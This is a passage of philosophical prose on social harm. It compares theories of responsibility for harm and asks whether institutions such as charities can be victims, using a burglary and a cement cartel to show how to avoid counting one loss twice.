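Conte and Paolucci hold anyone who has the power to reduce a harm responsible for it. Power matters to Young too, but she holds people responsible only if their actions connect them to the harm. Under her restriction, a stranger on another continent isn't responsible for Sandy's eviction merely because he could have paid her deposit. Young's refusal to assign blame is harder to defend. A retailer that could easily have improved conditions but has ignored the problem for twenty years seems to deserve some blame, as it would under the 2004 theory.

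### Whether an institution can be a victim

A burglar steals 50,000 euros from a charity that would have spent it on 10,000 hot meals. Conte and Paolucci count institutions among the possible victims of social harm, so they would say he has harmed the charity as well as the people it feeds.

One argument for this view is that an organisation can have goals that can't be inferred from those of its members. The committee that cut pay had decided on something every member opposed, and a charity can keep the same purpose for a century while all its staff, donors and clients change. Another argument is that an observer can identify the charity as a victim immediately. The people who would have eaten the meals next winter may not yet know that they will need them, but the charity can report the theft today and ask for its money back.

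The reply is that only people matter in the end. If a charity for the victims of a disease loses its funds a week after doctors have wiped the disease out, it can no longer achieve its goal of helping patients, but there are no patients left to help. If no donor or employee minds either, it is hard to see why the loss should trouble anyone. Someone who holds this view can still speak of harm to charities as shorthand for harm to people.

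Both sides have to avoid counting one loss twice. The charity has lost the power to serve 10,000 meals and hungry people have lost the power to eat them, but only 10,000 meals are missing. Accountants face the same problem when one company owns another, and they remove the overlap before adding up the accounts.

Adding a group's loss to its members' losses can count the same harm twice. Suppose five cement makers agree to keep prices high, and a court breaks up their agreement. The firms lose 10 million euros a year, and builders gain 12 million. On the broad definition, the court has harmed the firms, just as the neighbour harmed the attacker when she took his knife, and it had as good a reason. If the cartel is also an agent with goals of its own, it has lost the power to achieve them, but its loss is the same 10 million that the firms lost. An observer who counted that loss twice would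 set 20 million against the builders' 12 million and wrongly conclude that the court had done more harm than good.

We should treat institutions as victims when deciding who may complain and who should receive repair, but judge how serious the loss is by what happens to people. To check whether an institution's loss and people's losses overlap, an observer can ask whether repairing one would also repair the other. Suppose a burglar steals 50,000 euros that a charity needs to serve meals over the winter. If he returns the money the next morning, the charity can serve every meal, so there was only one loss to repair. If he returns it in spring, the charity has its money back, but the people who went hungry that winter have suffered a separate loss that the refund does not repair.
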